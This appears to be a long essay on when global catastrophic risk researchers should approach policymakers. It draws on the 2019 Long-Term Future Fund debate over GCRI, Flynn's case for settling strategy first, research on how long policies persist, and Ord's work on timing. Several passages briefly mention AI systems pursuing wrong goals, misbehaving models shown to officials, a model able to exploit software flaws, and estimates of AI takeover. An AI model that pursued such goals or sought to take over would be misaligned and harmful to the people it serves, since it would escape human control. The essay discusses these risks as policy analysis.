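# Whether to take global catastrophic risk research to policymakers while the field is young

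## The field, the terms and the 2019 exchange that posed the question

Global catastrophic risk (GCR) is the risk of an event that does serious damage to humanity worldwide, up to and including extinction. The usual candidates are nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A small research field studies how likely such events are, how they would unfold and what would prevent them or limit the damage. Governments control much of what might help, so researchers have to decide when to approach them. Some think the field should first work out which risks matter most, what reduces them and what to ask governments to do, because they fear that badly timed advocacy is hard to undo. Others think that waiting wastes rare chances to influence policy, and that researchers learn a lot about what is useful by talking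 to policymakers.

### From warnings to a research field

Scientists warned governments about catastrophe long before it became an academic subject. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, start with the physicists uneasy about the atomic bomb, including Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein. By their account, these scientists and their successors mainly wanted to alert policymakers and the public, and did little research on how a catastrophe would happen or how likely it was.

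The academic field dates from the 2000s. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for outcomes that would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In 2008 he and Milan Ćirković edited the book that brought the term "global catastrophic risk" into common use. This broader term includes existential risks as the most extreme cases. Some authors apply it only to events that kill at least a tenth of the world's population, but Sundaram and Mani found no definition that the whole field accepts. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 and has since closed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small think tank, both date from 2011, and the Future of Life Institute followed in 2014.

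Jehn, Engler and colleagues measured the resulting literature in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found 3,437 documents that mention either term. They used software to group documents with overlapping reference lists, then discarded groups unrelated to risks to humanity, such as work on the "existential risk" of a patient's illness. They kept 1,105 documents and described ten clusters, with AI the most common topic and climate change close behind. Output rose from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, though some of these only touch on the subject. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed around 60% of the publications, and about three quarters of all authors were men. Sundaram and Mani ran a cruder search of the Scopus database up to 2024 and found 455 articles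 for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk".

Both searches miss a lot. Much of the technical work on AI risk appears on web forums, which scholarly catalogues do not cover. Specialists on nuclear war had their own literature decades before the term GCR existed, and most of them still do not use it. So some of the field's apparent youth comes from its vocabulary, since parts of what it covers were studied long before they were grouped into a single subject.

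### What "early stage" could mean

Someone who calls the field "early" may mean that few people work in it, that they share no methods, or that they agree on no recommendations. The remedy depends on which is meant, since funders can fix a shortage of people by hiring but can't bring about agreement as directly.

The field has improved most in headcount. Jehn and colleagues regard GCR research as firmly established, and GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, took in its largest-ever cohort of year-long visitors in 2025 (GovAI 2025). But the growth is patchy. GCRI's *Letter from the Executive Director* (2024) reported that the institute was ending the year with its smallest team ever. In May 2025 Sundaram and Mani knew of no institute in Asia or Africa devoted explicitly to GCR.

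The field's methods are still young. Researchers use horizon scanning, structured expert consultation and scenarios, but Sundaram and Mani found it hard to name any overall approach. Jehn and colleagues found no journal that covers the whole field, and few conferences. The methods are weakest at estimating the probability of catastrophes. Jehn and colleagues cite earlier reviewers who found many techniques in use, of very uneven quality, and complained that existential risk researchers often rely on the flawed ones.

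At the end of 2025 there was also little agreement on what governments should do. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) covers five risks, from climate change to near-Earth asteroids, and offers proposals on each. The only point common to all the proposals is that the world needs better global governance, which is too general for any minister to act on. On narrower questions, researchers sometimes disagree outright. Solar geoengineering, for example, would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, and the papers on it that Jehn and colleagues reviewed were divided on whether it would do more harm than the warming it is meant to counter.

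In 2022 the United States passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires national disaster planning to take such risks into account. Officials may therefore already be asking researchers for advice, even though the researchers still disagree about strategy.

### Four kinds of policy work

People who argue about "policy work" often mean different activities. Policy research is the study of what governments could do and what effects it would have, whether or not anyone shows them the results. In 2025, for example, Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, paid the Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the American Enterprise Institute to study how to end a nuclear war once deterrence has failed.

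Policy outreach is any direct contact meant to inform or influence policymakers. Sundaram and Mani's review is a mild case of it. They wrote it for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, which wanted a basic introduction to the risks and how governments manage them.

Policy advocacy is outreach that presses for a particular decision, such as a law or a budget line. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report*, the think tank issued 97 recommendations during the year, urging government and business to act and setting out how. Making such a recommendation requires being right about its effects, which writing an introductory review does not.

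Capacity-building means acquiring skills, contacts and standing that people can later use to influence policy. Alumni of GovAI's programmes went on in 2025 to the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places. Those placements may prove useful even if nobody yet knows what the alumni should recommend. Some capacity-building serves research first. Baum (2024), in *2024 Annual Report*, describes a GCRI programme in which staff advised 23 people on how to get more involved in the field and made 16 introductions for them.

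### The 2019 exchange

An argument over one grant application made these distinctions explicit. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations from people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and spends them on improving humanity's long-run prospects. In early 2019 its managers received almost 100 applications, including GCRI's. In April the fund recommended 23 grants totaling $923,150, none of them to GCRI (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

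The managers at first scored each application from −5 to +5 and discussed every one that had at least one supporter. Some of them felt that this favoured projects everyone vaguely liked but nobody was excited about, so late in the round they let each manager allot part of the budget more independently. The two procedures produced nearly the same list. The managers chose the second, under which one manager's enthusiasm could be enough for a grant if no other manager vetoed it.

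Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's five voting members, supported GCRI, but not strongly. He posted his feedback in the discussion under the fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). He wrote that GCR policy was not his expertise, that his opinions in the fund's discussion had been fairly weak, and that nobody should take his views for the fund's. He said he had been "quite positive" about the grant and was only explaining what would have made him very excited about it. His doubts therefore do not explain the fund's decision.

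GCRI's papers were better than he had expected, especially *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War*, which collects and analyses cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. His main hesitation was that he could not tell whom the institute was trying to reach. If it was policymakers, he was "broadly not super excited about reaching out to policy makers at this stage" of the field's strategic understanding. He added that he was too confused about policy capacity-building to recommend it strongly. He felt able to judge capacity-building when it meant creating research institutions that recruit very talented people to think about the long-term future. He did not have the sense that GCRI's papers were aimed at making progress on what he saw as the field's fundamental confusions, a set of broad strategic questions and some technical problems.

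Habryka combined two separate doubts. The first is that outreach is worth less while the strategic questions stay open, and Carrick Flynn had made a related case about AI in a 2017 essay. The second is only an admission that Habryka did not know how to value contacts and standing in government, which is a reason to ask somebody who does. He did not argue that outreach would do harm, only that it would probably not add much to the field's conceptual progress. That is likely true, but conceptual progress is the aim of research, not necessarily of outreach. A person who briefs officials on nuclear near-misses hopes to make a war less likely, and may not care whether the briefing advances theory.

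Seth Baum, GCRI's executive director and one of the two most published authors in Jehn and colleagues' data, replied at length. He said that GCRI writes for several audiences, including policymakers.

On the value of outreach, Baum said he had heard doubts like Habryka's from others in the community, and had noticed that people who do no outreach are much less comfortable with it than people who do. He thought this discomfort was holding the community back. He granted that some of the work is delicate, for instance when a briefing might draw attention to the dangerous side of a technology, but said that those who do it are alert to the problem and that a fair amount of the rest is mundane. The difference in comfort is weaker evidence than it seems, because practitioners may be comfortable from knowing the work is safe, or people who already think it safe may be the ones who take it up. Baum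 also gave no example of outreach that had changed a decision. He said a comment thread was not the place for a long discussion, but that he hoped to write one.

Baum's better argument was that Habryka had lumped research and outreach together. Much of GCRI's policy work was research, which is worth funding when people are unsure what to tell governments. Baum was not certain what "this stage" of strategic understanding referred to, but he thought that groups like his could improve that understanding if funded. This answers much of the objection to policy research, because a funder who wants to settle strategy before approaching governments has no reason, on that ground, to reject the study of what governments could do. The doubt about outreach itself remains unanswered.

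Baum also questioned who had done the reviewing. He said that if Habryka did not know policy outreach, someone who did should have assessed that part of the proposal. He suggested that the fund might try a form of peer review, and offered to review some proposals himself. He also said that reviewers tend to favour their own discipline, which puts interdisciplinary work like GCRI's at a disadvantage. Habryka agreed about interdisciplinary work. He explained that he was not the fund's policy expert, only the member with the most time to write publicly, and that his view had played a partial role. Elsewhere in the Long-Term Future Fund discussion, he said that when the managers had only the application to go on, a sound judgement took at least 5 and often 10 more hours. The managers were volunteers with other full-time jobs. Baum's point about expertise is still a fair one in the wider dispute,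 because a funder who cannot assess outreach will tend to find it unconvincing whether or not it works.

The longest part of the exchange was about whether GCRI did fundamental research. Baum named three papers that he thought did. One compared the importance of extinction with that of catastrophes short of extinction, another examined how to reduce GCR in a world mostly not devoted to the task, and the third set out an agenda for finding the best ways to reduce all such risks together. Habryka had read two of them before making his recommendation and thought they mostly repeated earlier ideas. When pressed on what he meant by fundamental confusions, he offered what he himself called a bad test, which was whether the research would help the best people at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety group) and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy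 make better decisions. He thought most of GCRI's papers failed this test, though the nuclear war paper might pass.

Baum replied that these organisations had far larger budgets than GCRI, and that nobody had funded GCRI to find out what their staff did not know. Almost all of GCRI's funding was for narrower work on particular risks, though he had always wanted to work on the big questions. He defended the paper on extinction as a consensus document, in which many co-authors had to agree on every claim. Neither man made much of the fact that GCRI had framed the paper Habryka valued most for a policy audience, partly because its sponsor wanted that. This counts against the view that policy-facing and fundamental research inherently conflict, though one paper cannot show that they generally go together.

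The two did not settle the matter. Habryka regarded the public thread as one step in a continuing review, since GCRI could apply again within months. The same round had included $17,900 for a two-day workshop on careers in AI governance, so the fund was willing to pay for some capacity-building in policy. As the fund grew, more money depended on such judgements. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* reports that its managers made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. In 2022 a former grantee complained in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* that the fund hardly ever supported new policy projects.

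### A question one can test

The disagreement between Habryka and Baum is hard to check as they left it, because "this stage" has no measure. A more specific version starts from a given state of knowledge about a risk and about what reduces it, then adds one unit of resources, such as the money that pays an experienced person's salary for a year. How much would the risk fall if that person spent the year in contact with policymakers, and how much if they spent it on research?

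The choice is between one more year of research and one more year of outreach to policymakers. Evidence that research has been valuable on average, or that one famous briefing changed history, doesn't settle it. The comparison also includes indirect effects, since research can help target later outreach, and researchers who spend a year among officials can learn which of their questions matter to a decision. Funders already make this choice. Founders Pledge, for example, divided its 2025 grants between research and building the capacity to reduce risks.

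Evidence can help answer both halves of the question. If an informed person would ask much the same of governments after a period of research as before it, waiting for that research achieved little. Outreach can be judged by whether it changed what officials decided, and whether those decisions still look right in light of later research. The answer may differ between risks, since people have studied nuclear war for some eighty years and the dangers of advanced AI for far fewer. It may also differ between activities, since a briefing on known facts requires much less settled knowledge than a draft law.

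## The argument for settling strategy first

Carrick Flynn argued for waiting in a career-advice essay posted in September 2017 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion board. He managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute but wrote in a personal capacity. Many capable people wanted to work on AI policy, and he thought most could contribute little directly for the time being. He wrote only about AI, but his reasoning would apply to any catastrophic risk that researchers understood as poorly.

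### Flynn's premises

Flynn separated AI strategy research, which asks how humanity can best get through the arrival of advanced AI, from policy implementation, which includes lobbying, politics and other work to get measures adopted. He thought slow progress on the research was holding up implementation. He saw the strategic questions as too vague and entangled for an economist or a lawyer to answer. They first needed what he called disentanglement research, which turns such questions into ones that other people can study. Flynn said he had tried this himself and failed. He considered the talent for it rare and named Nick Bostrom as someone who had it.

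Ben Garfinkel, who helped Flynn with the essay, gave the example of asking how AI might plausibly develop and how good policy would differ in each case. AI might improve steadily, as industrial technology did, or it might jump from roughly present-day systems to ones that outdo humans at nearly everything. With a good classification of these scenarios, researchers could at least say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C.

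Flynn did not number his premises, but his argument needs four:

1. Which policies are right depends on strategic questions that nobody has answered yet.
2. Research can answer those questions soon enough to be useful.
3. Early policy choices are hard to reverse, so a wrong choice can cost more than a late one.
4. People who hold back now can mobilise quickly once the direction is clear.

It follows that the field should do research and prepare, and leave most concrete policy alone for now.

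Flynn thought nobody could yet say whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether there should be a national AI lab, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents, which would mean paying for the harm even if they had taken reasonable care. He did not work through these examples, but it is easy to see how the intellectual property question depends on strategy. Tighter law would probably keep advanced AI in fewer hands. Whether that is good depends on whether a world with a few powerful developers is safer than one with many, which Flynn also listed as an open question. He also distrusted rules of thumb from other fields, because he had heard at least minimally plausible arguments that openness and antitrust law might do harm in the case of AI, and that invasive surveillance might help.

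Flynn made an exception for a few robust recommendations. He thought governments should fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he thought they should fund joint research projects in neutral countries. But Miles Brundage, who commented on a draft, pointed out that people can agree that arms races are bad without knowing the best way to avoid one, and that a big new international project might leak information or politicise the subject. Lee Sharkey liked the idea of joint projects but found very little written about it, and concluded that it was more a priority for research than a recommendation.

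Flynn advised people to leave advocacy for later and, in the meantime, to build skills and credentials and seek influential positions, especially in the US federal government. He thought a huge effort might be needed during a very narrow period, and he wanted people in place before it came.

The essay is now marked "No longer endorsed" above its summary, with no reason given. About three years after it appeared, a reader asked in the comments for an updated assessment, and nobody replied. Flynn later became a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre in Washington, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn* profile. The essay had urged people to take jobs of roughly that kind, so his taking one does little to explain why he dropped it. The argument still matters because, by his account, there was a wide consensus in his community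 against proposing concrete policy too early.

### How much policy depends on the open questions

Flynn's question about a national AI lab has held up well as an example, because a specialist still could not answer it yes or no eight years later. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Nick Marsh considered the same idea in the context of 2025, calling it a "Manhattan Project for AI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) He thought such a project might reduce racing between American companies, but could also very easily do harm, by concentrating power or through ordinary government incompetence.

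Liability has fared only slightly better. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (April 2023), Luke Muehlhauser favoured clearer liability for AI developers. He led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, so he had unusual reason to want an answer, but he did not say whether liability should be strict. He also warned that any of the twelve ideas might do more harm than good.

Both examples concern policy advocacy, where the premise is strongest. It is a much weaker objection to a briefing on what AI companies say they are trying to build, because an official can use that information whatever the right liability rule turns out to be. It also doesn't count against policy research. Jade Leung, another of Flynn's reviewers, noticed that his scheme had no obvious place for research into which policy mechanisms would work, and Baum later made much the same complaint to Habryka.

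### Whether research clears the bottleneck

One commenter doubted that the bottleneck would ever clear. The commenter argued that foreseeing every way a policy could go wrong is a bit like foreseeing every flaw in an AI system's design, except that policy mistakes are more likely to be correctable. Some opportunities might last only one to five years, the commenter added, so it might be better to start, get feedback and adjust.

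Another commenter, klevanoff, agreed with most of the essay but thought AI strategy was full of "wicked problems". The phrase comes from *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), which argues that the search for a scientific basis for social policy is bound to fail. In their view, science developed to deal with "tame" problems, whereas nobody can definitively describe a policy problem, and a society with many values has no undisputed public good to aim at. If AI strategy is like that, confidence in most recommendations will stay fairly low however long people study it, so low confidence today is a poor reason to wait.

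The idea of wicked problems also causes difficulty for people who would rather start and adjust. FoAM, an arts and research network, lists ten characteristics of such problems from the 1973 paper. One is that every solution is a "one-shot operation", with no chance to learn by trial and error. Anyone who accepts the whole list has to give up on both clarity through research and safe experimentation. klevanoff took a middle position, proposing to make reversible mistakes early, while they do little harm, but admitted that people may not know which mistakes are reversible and suggested that somebody study this.

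The evidence up to 2023 mostly supports the doubters. In 2021 Muehlhauser reported that, after hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in AI governance, he had found very little consensus on which would even do more good than harm. There might have been less agreement than a few years before. In late 2022 Rethink Priorities, a think tank, sent a survey to 229 people it thought knowledgeable about the subject, and 107 replied. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* listed 53 possible goals. The project started from the view that limited strategic clarity still seemed to be a key bottleneck, five years after Flynn had called it one.

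But a failure to make progress means less if few people tried. One reader told Muehlhauser that this work looked badly neglected, because they had seen hardly any of the exercises they would expect from a serious attempt, such as mapping near-term futures or testing a range of options against them. And some things did become clearer. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who five years earlier had thought that the danger of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals would take some very deep insight to resolve. He now saw about 40 known measures, none of which seemed that hard, that would probably remove much of the problem if companies adopted them. The essay also concedes that nobody reliably knows how to make a superintelligence safe. So research, together with several years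 of watching the technology develop, produced a list of useful things to do, but not the clear overall picture that Flynn wanted before anyone went to governments.

### What researchers learn from officials

Flynn's argument holds only if strategy research can go ahead without much contact with governments. A commenter with experience of the medical establishment thought it could not. The commenter wrote that if ten clever outsiders produced hypotheses about how that establishment works, somebody with years inside it could refute them in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments and companies, which are just as complicated. Researchers might do better to work with these institutions on less important matters first, to learn how they behave.

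Muehlhauser came close to this view in 2021. He advised most people who wanted to do strategy research to first gain experience in a key government or a leading AI company, ideally both, so that they understood the opportunities and constraints there. His advice puts contact with officials before good strategy research, which is nearly the reverse of Flynn's order.

The head of CeSIA says that two years of meetings with European and international officials changed his research priorities. He had once thought that there were already enough demonstrations of AI systems behaving dangerously. He now uses one study of misbehaving models in every presentation to policymakers and wants more such research, because officials' doubt that advanced models could be dangerous at all is one of the main obstacles he meets. He also wants to know what moves a minister's adviser from worrying about cyberattacks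 to worrying about losing control of AI, a question that almost nobody studies systematically. His priorities also changed because the European Union was about to start enforcing its code of practice for AI companies in August 2026, which made it urgent to work out which risk assessment methods regulators should demand.

Governments can also get data that researchers can't. Marsh notes that a significant share of advanced AI development already happens in secret. He proposes that US intelligence agencies locate large data centres abroad, and that the government use existing legal powers to make American companies account for their computing power. A researcher who wants to know how far ahead one country is may have to persuade a government to find out.

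Working with policymakers also has drawbacks. Habryka said in 2022 that many of the policy people he had interviewed found it very hard to think clearly once they were embedded in government. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now regards as a mistake. He also describes how about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, sent an international consultation a joint text that named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. People who learn what officials will listen to may also learn to stop mentioning the rest.

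Officials are most useful on questions about their own institutions, such as what an agency has the staff to enforce. They have no special knowledge of whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden, and Flynn's hardest questions were of that kind. The case for learning through contact also rests on a thought experiment and the testimony of practitioners, one of whom says he has a stake in the matter. That case supports conversations and briefings much better than it supports pressing for a law, because a researcher can learn from a bad meeting and hold a better one next month.

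### How long early choices last

Flynn said that it is hard to pass the opposite of a law people have recently lobbied for and passed, and much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. *How long do policy changes matter?* now provides good evidence about laws. In it, Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies that American voters or legislators had put to close referendums since 1900. He compared proposals that barely passed with ones that barely failed. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so any later difference is probably due to the vote. Passing a proposal made it more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. He found similar persistence in legislation by Congress and in referendums abroad.

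This large effect supports Flynn, but it is well short of permanence. The gap would have been 100 points if every narrow result had stood forever. Freitas-Groff also found somewhat less persistence for policies on subjects likely to attract more interest after the vote. An early AI law may therefore be easier to revise than an obscure rule about laboratories, though the difference he found was not dramatic.

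Proposals that fail leave more room for another try. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method on local referendums about preserving land. Places where a proposal barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums on average than places where one barely passed, and passed about 0.28 more, so over half of the extra attempts succeeded. Advocates who lose narrowly can often try again, but a bad proposal that passes may stay in force for decades. Land preservation is a familiar local issue, however, and a failed campaign on an unfamiliar global risk might do more lasting damage to its sponsors' reputation.

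Persistence also weakens the case for waiting in one respect. klevanoff pointed out that if researchers hold back, other people, most of them less concerned with rigour and public welfare, will write the laws and gain the standing that comes with being early. Those laws will be just as hard to undo. Flynn's premise is therefore a reason for researchers to be careful about what they ask for, but it doesn't show that silence is the careful option, because that depends on what governments would do without them.

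### Waiting and then moving fast

Flynn expected people who had prepared quietly to act on short notice. The experience of the think tank CeSIA in 2026 suggests that this is difficult even for an organisation that already talks to policymakers. In April, Anthropic restricted its new model Mythos because it could find and exploit software flaws, and for a while officials paid attention to AI risk. CeSIA's head had been meeting policymakers for two years by then. He says his team tried to use this attention but made mistakes and was too slow. He concludes that both the analysis and the relationships have to exist before the event.

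Part of the reason is that persuasion takes repetition. He cites work by the political scientists Broockman and Kalla, who found that ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, although this is among the most effective methods known. He expects almost nothing from a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff who has twenty other priorities. The figure may not apply to ministers' advisers, but it is hard to see why busier people would be quicker to persuade.

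This does not refute Flynn's advice, because he wanted people in government before the moment came, and somebody who has spent five years in a ministry already has relationships there. But it means preparation can't consist only of degrees and reading.

Habryka had a more basic objection to preparing in this way. Replying to the former grantee's 2022 complaint about the Long-Term Future Fund, he said he was probably the most sceptical of its managers about policy work, and particularly doubted plans that amounted to getting smarter people into government. He had seen these fail a good number of times, and he thought seeking power without a specific use for it was somewhat uncooperative and bad for his community's thinking. He did not think there had been any real policy successes for the long-term future. The former grantee, admitting to bias, answered that a UK parliamentary group had improved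 the country's policy on managing risks.

Habryka was thus more skeptical in 2022 than Flynn had been in 2017. Flynn thought it was too early to know what to ask for but sensible to gain influence in the meantime, while Habryka also doubted that gaining influence was sensible. He said he asked applicants for AI safety research the same types of questions, but framed them a bit more optimistically because he thought at least some of that research was more likely to work and bad research was less likely to do harm. The other managers were more optimistic to varying degrees, and one said that Habryka was rarely the main evaluator of policy applications.

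### Biosecurity and AI are at different stages

The same 2022 discussion shows that GCR research is at different stages in different fields. Habryka said that far more people agreed that certain biosecurity measures would definitely help than agreed on anything similar for AI. A colleague at the fund was much less conceptually confused about biosecurity policy than about AI policy, and was ready to support a good part of the Apollo report, a 2021 plan by an American commission for defence against biological threats. Habryka accepted that this explained part of the difference. Muehlhauser had reported the same contrast a year earlier, from his experience at Open Philanthropy. These are the impressions of a few funders, but those funders disagreed about policy work in general.

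A field's age does not explain the contrast. Nuclear war is a much older subject, yet the EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* page includes two projects from 2022 meant to sort through basic disagreements about how to reduce nuclear risk. Whether research is ready for policymakers depends more on the particular proposal, as comparing two proposals shows.

The biosecurity proposal is to make DNA suppliers screen their orders. Companies make DNA on request, and a customer could in principle order parts of a dangerous virus. A supplier that screens compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and checks who is buying. Before pressing for a law, an advocate needs to know that screening catches dangerous orders reasonably often and doesn't delay legitimate research much, and that the law would cover enough suppliers to stop buyers from going elsewhere. Some of this is technically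 hard, for instance when a buyer splits an order between several companies, but specialists can investigate it, partly by placing test orders. The advocate does not need to know whether the next pandemic is more likely to start in a laboratory or an animal market, because screening is fairly cheap and worth having across a wide range of answers.

The head of CeSIA calls screening the standard example of an obvious measure that advances extremely slowly. People had long advocated it, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but in mid-2026 it was still not mandatory. More strategy research would probably have done little to speed it up.

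Export controls on advanced AI chips, which the United States uses to limit China's access to computing power, are a much harder case. In Marsh's analysis, the controls help by keeping China behind if advanced AI is coming soon and the American government intends to build up a lead and use it to make AI safe. But they also encourage smuggling, and because smuggled chips are hard to count, any later agreement to slow down would be harder to verify. The controls also push China to build its own chip industry, after which the restrictions no longer work.

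Export controls could help or hinder negotiations. If the United States wants an agreement and China is reluctant, a stronger American position might persuade China to negotiate. If both governments are about equally interested, making the race less dangerous for the United States could shrink the range of terms that both would accept. An advocate of export controls therefore needs a view on how soon advanced AI will arrive, whether an agreement is a realistic aim, and how badly each side wants one. How fast China can replace the chips is an ordinary research question, but these three are much like the questions Flynn listed in 2017. Marsh reports that opinions on the controls differ even within AI Futures, the forecasting group that published his piece.

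He is confident about some other AI proposals, such as a congressional committee to investigate the subject, so the variation within AI is also wide. The commenter WillPearson had suggested that people who cared about general AI use this variation by working on policy for the narrow systems already in use, building a reputation there, and staying in touch with those doing the disentangling.

### When strategy is settled enough

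Flynn told his readers to wait until the overall strategic picture was clear, but he did not say how anyone would recognise that moment. Rittel and Webber hold that wicked problems have no stopping rule, so on their view it would never arrive. Flynn's exception for robust recommendations suggests a more usable test, applied to one proposal at a time. Strategy is settled enough for a proposal if no plausible answer to the open questions would make it harmful, or if its expected benefit outweighs the risk of such an answer, allowing for how hard the measure would be to undo. DNA screening seems to pass this test, but chip export controls fail it if Marsh is right about them. klevanoff would add that research should also stop when its likely benefits no longer justify the effort.

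People with the same knowledge will still disagree about what counts as too unlikely. The policy analyst Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that hasty action will lock in bad rules, and he wants high confidence before the government intervenes. CeSIA's head replies that if the chance of AI systems taking over is about 50%, the danger of doing nothing is far greater than the danger of lock-in. He attributes most of the disagreement to Ball's much lower estimate of that chance. Further study of policy options would not bring their views closer unless it also changed one of their estimates.

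Someone who wants to wait could set a stopping rule by stating in advance which questions matter for a given proposal, which answers would change the recommendation, and when to go ahead regardless. Flynn named questions but didn't say which answers would change the recommendation or set a date. When Muehlhauser published his twelve policy ideas in 2023, he said that none had received enough scrutiny and that, as far as he knew, none was detailed enough to implement immediately. He shared them because many people were asking him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI.

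## Weighing the gain from waiting against the chance of missing the moment

A researcher who waits until her policy ideas are better may find that nobody is asking for them any more. How much that should worry her depends on how much she would learn by waiting and how likely the opportunity is to disappear in the meantime.

### When work on a distant danger is worth most

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) is a short essay on when an hour of work against existential risk does the most good. Ord, a philosopher who later wrote *The Precipice*, a book on such risks, described one effect that favours later work and four that favour an early start. He did not discuss outreach as such, but the effects apply to it and favour different timing for different kinds.

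Nearsightedness is the effect that favours delay. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learns that AI was not the main danger, that others would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Nearsightedness is a good reason to delay advocating for a specific law, which may regulate the wrong thing, but not to avoid meeting officials, because a contact in a health ministry is useful whichever pathogen turns out to matter.

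Course setting, Ord's term for work that corrects a mistaken course, is worth more the sooner it happens. He counted his own essay as an example, so this reasoning partly supports Flynn's view that strategy research should come early. The same reasoning favours early outreach when a government is heading the wrong way, say by building up a programme that will be hard to close, or when officials could tell researchers that their work is misdirected.

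Ord uses "self-improvement" for lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a university degree, better time management and political influence. Such gains favour an early start on capacity-building, though political influence needs more upkeep than a degree. Ministers lose elections and officials change jobs, so someone who made friends in a department ten years ago may have to start again.

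The potential for growth is another reason to favour early outreach. Ord thought that an hour of early movement building could very well produce a hundred hours of work later, and an official who takes up a subject early may likewise bring in colleagues. But a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

Some work also has serial depth, meaning that its stages have to follow one another, as the floors of a skyscraper do. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the business examples he knew of needed a couple of years' lead at most. The lead may be longer in government, where somebody has to draft a proposal, show it to the people who would enforce it, rewrite it and find a sponsor. Hiring more staff does not let all of these steps happen at once. So serial depth favours early outreach, at least for proposals that need many people's agreement.

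Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He did not measure either figure. He recommended putting more of the next decade's effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving more of the work on specific risks until afterwards. For AI, he relied on a survey in which experts' median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, so he assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. That decade ended in 2024, so his reasoning now gives much less support to delaying work on AI. It never gave much support to delaying work on pandemics, since the next one could begin in any year.

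### Planning without a date

Ord's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, is about how to plan when nobody knows when AI will become transformative. He defines this loosely as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks everyone should have a similarly wide spread, because well-informed people disagree and many are themselves unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually every mental task, but his forecast implies a 28% chance of such AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 37% after that.

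Ord describes two mistakes as common in policy circles. One is to use uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date is convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear. He thinks it will probably last until events arrive, when only the bluntest responses are left. In a reply to a reader of the forum version of *Broad Timelines*, he also rejected the scientific habit of staying silent until the evidence is strong, because policymakers need the partial evidence that exists. This is a reason not to wait for a clear picture of when the danger will come, but uncertainty about which laws would help may clear sooner.

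Ord does not conclude that everyone should hurry. A book takes about five years to have real influence, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book started now keeps 80% of its expected value. The same calculation would apply to five years spent earning a ministry's trust. If transformative AI arrives late, different people will be in power and the technology will have changed. He therefore advises people to be less willing to compromise their values to please today's leaders, or to say things that will look discredited if years pass without incident. An early briefing that predicts transformative AI in a single named year goes against that advice.

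One commenter agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should plan for an early date. The commenter put the chance that AI fully automates AI research and development at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter added that work aimed at an early date usually stays useful if the date is late, while work aimed at a late date tends to be less useful if the date is early.

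### How policy windows open and close

An opportunity can also close long before any danger arrives, because governments lose interest. The best-known account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government in the 1980s. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises Kingdon's three streams of policymaking. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should address. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and changes in the public mood. The streams meet during a policy window, a short period when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists and politicians have a motive to adopt it.

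Attention can shift to a problem overnight, but a proposal for major change may take years or decades to win acceptance. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) quotes Kingdon's warning that once a window opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". People who want change therefore prepare a solution and wait for a problem to attach it to. Ord was unsure about serial depth, the number of steps that must be done in sequence, but in politics it seems to be considerable.

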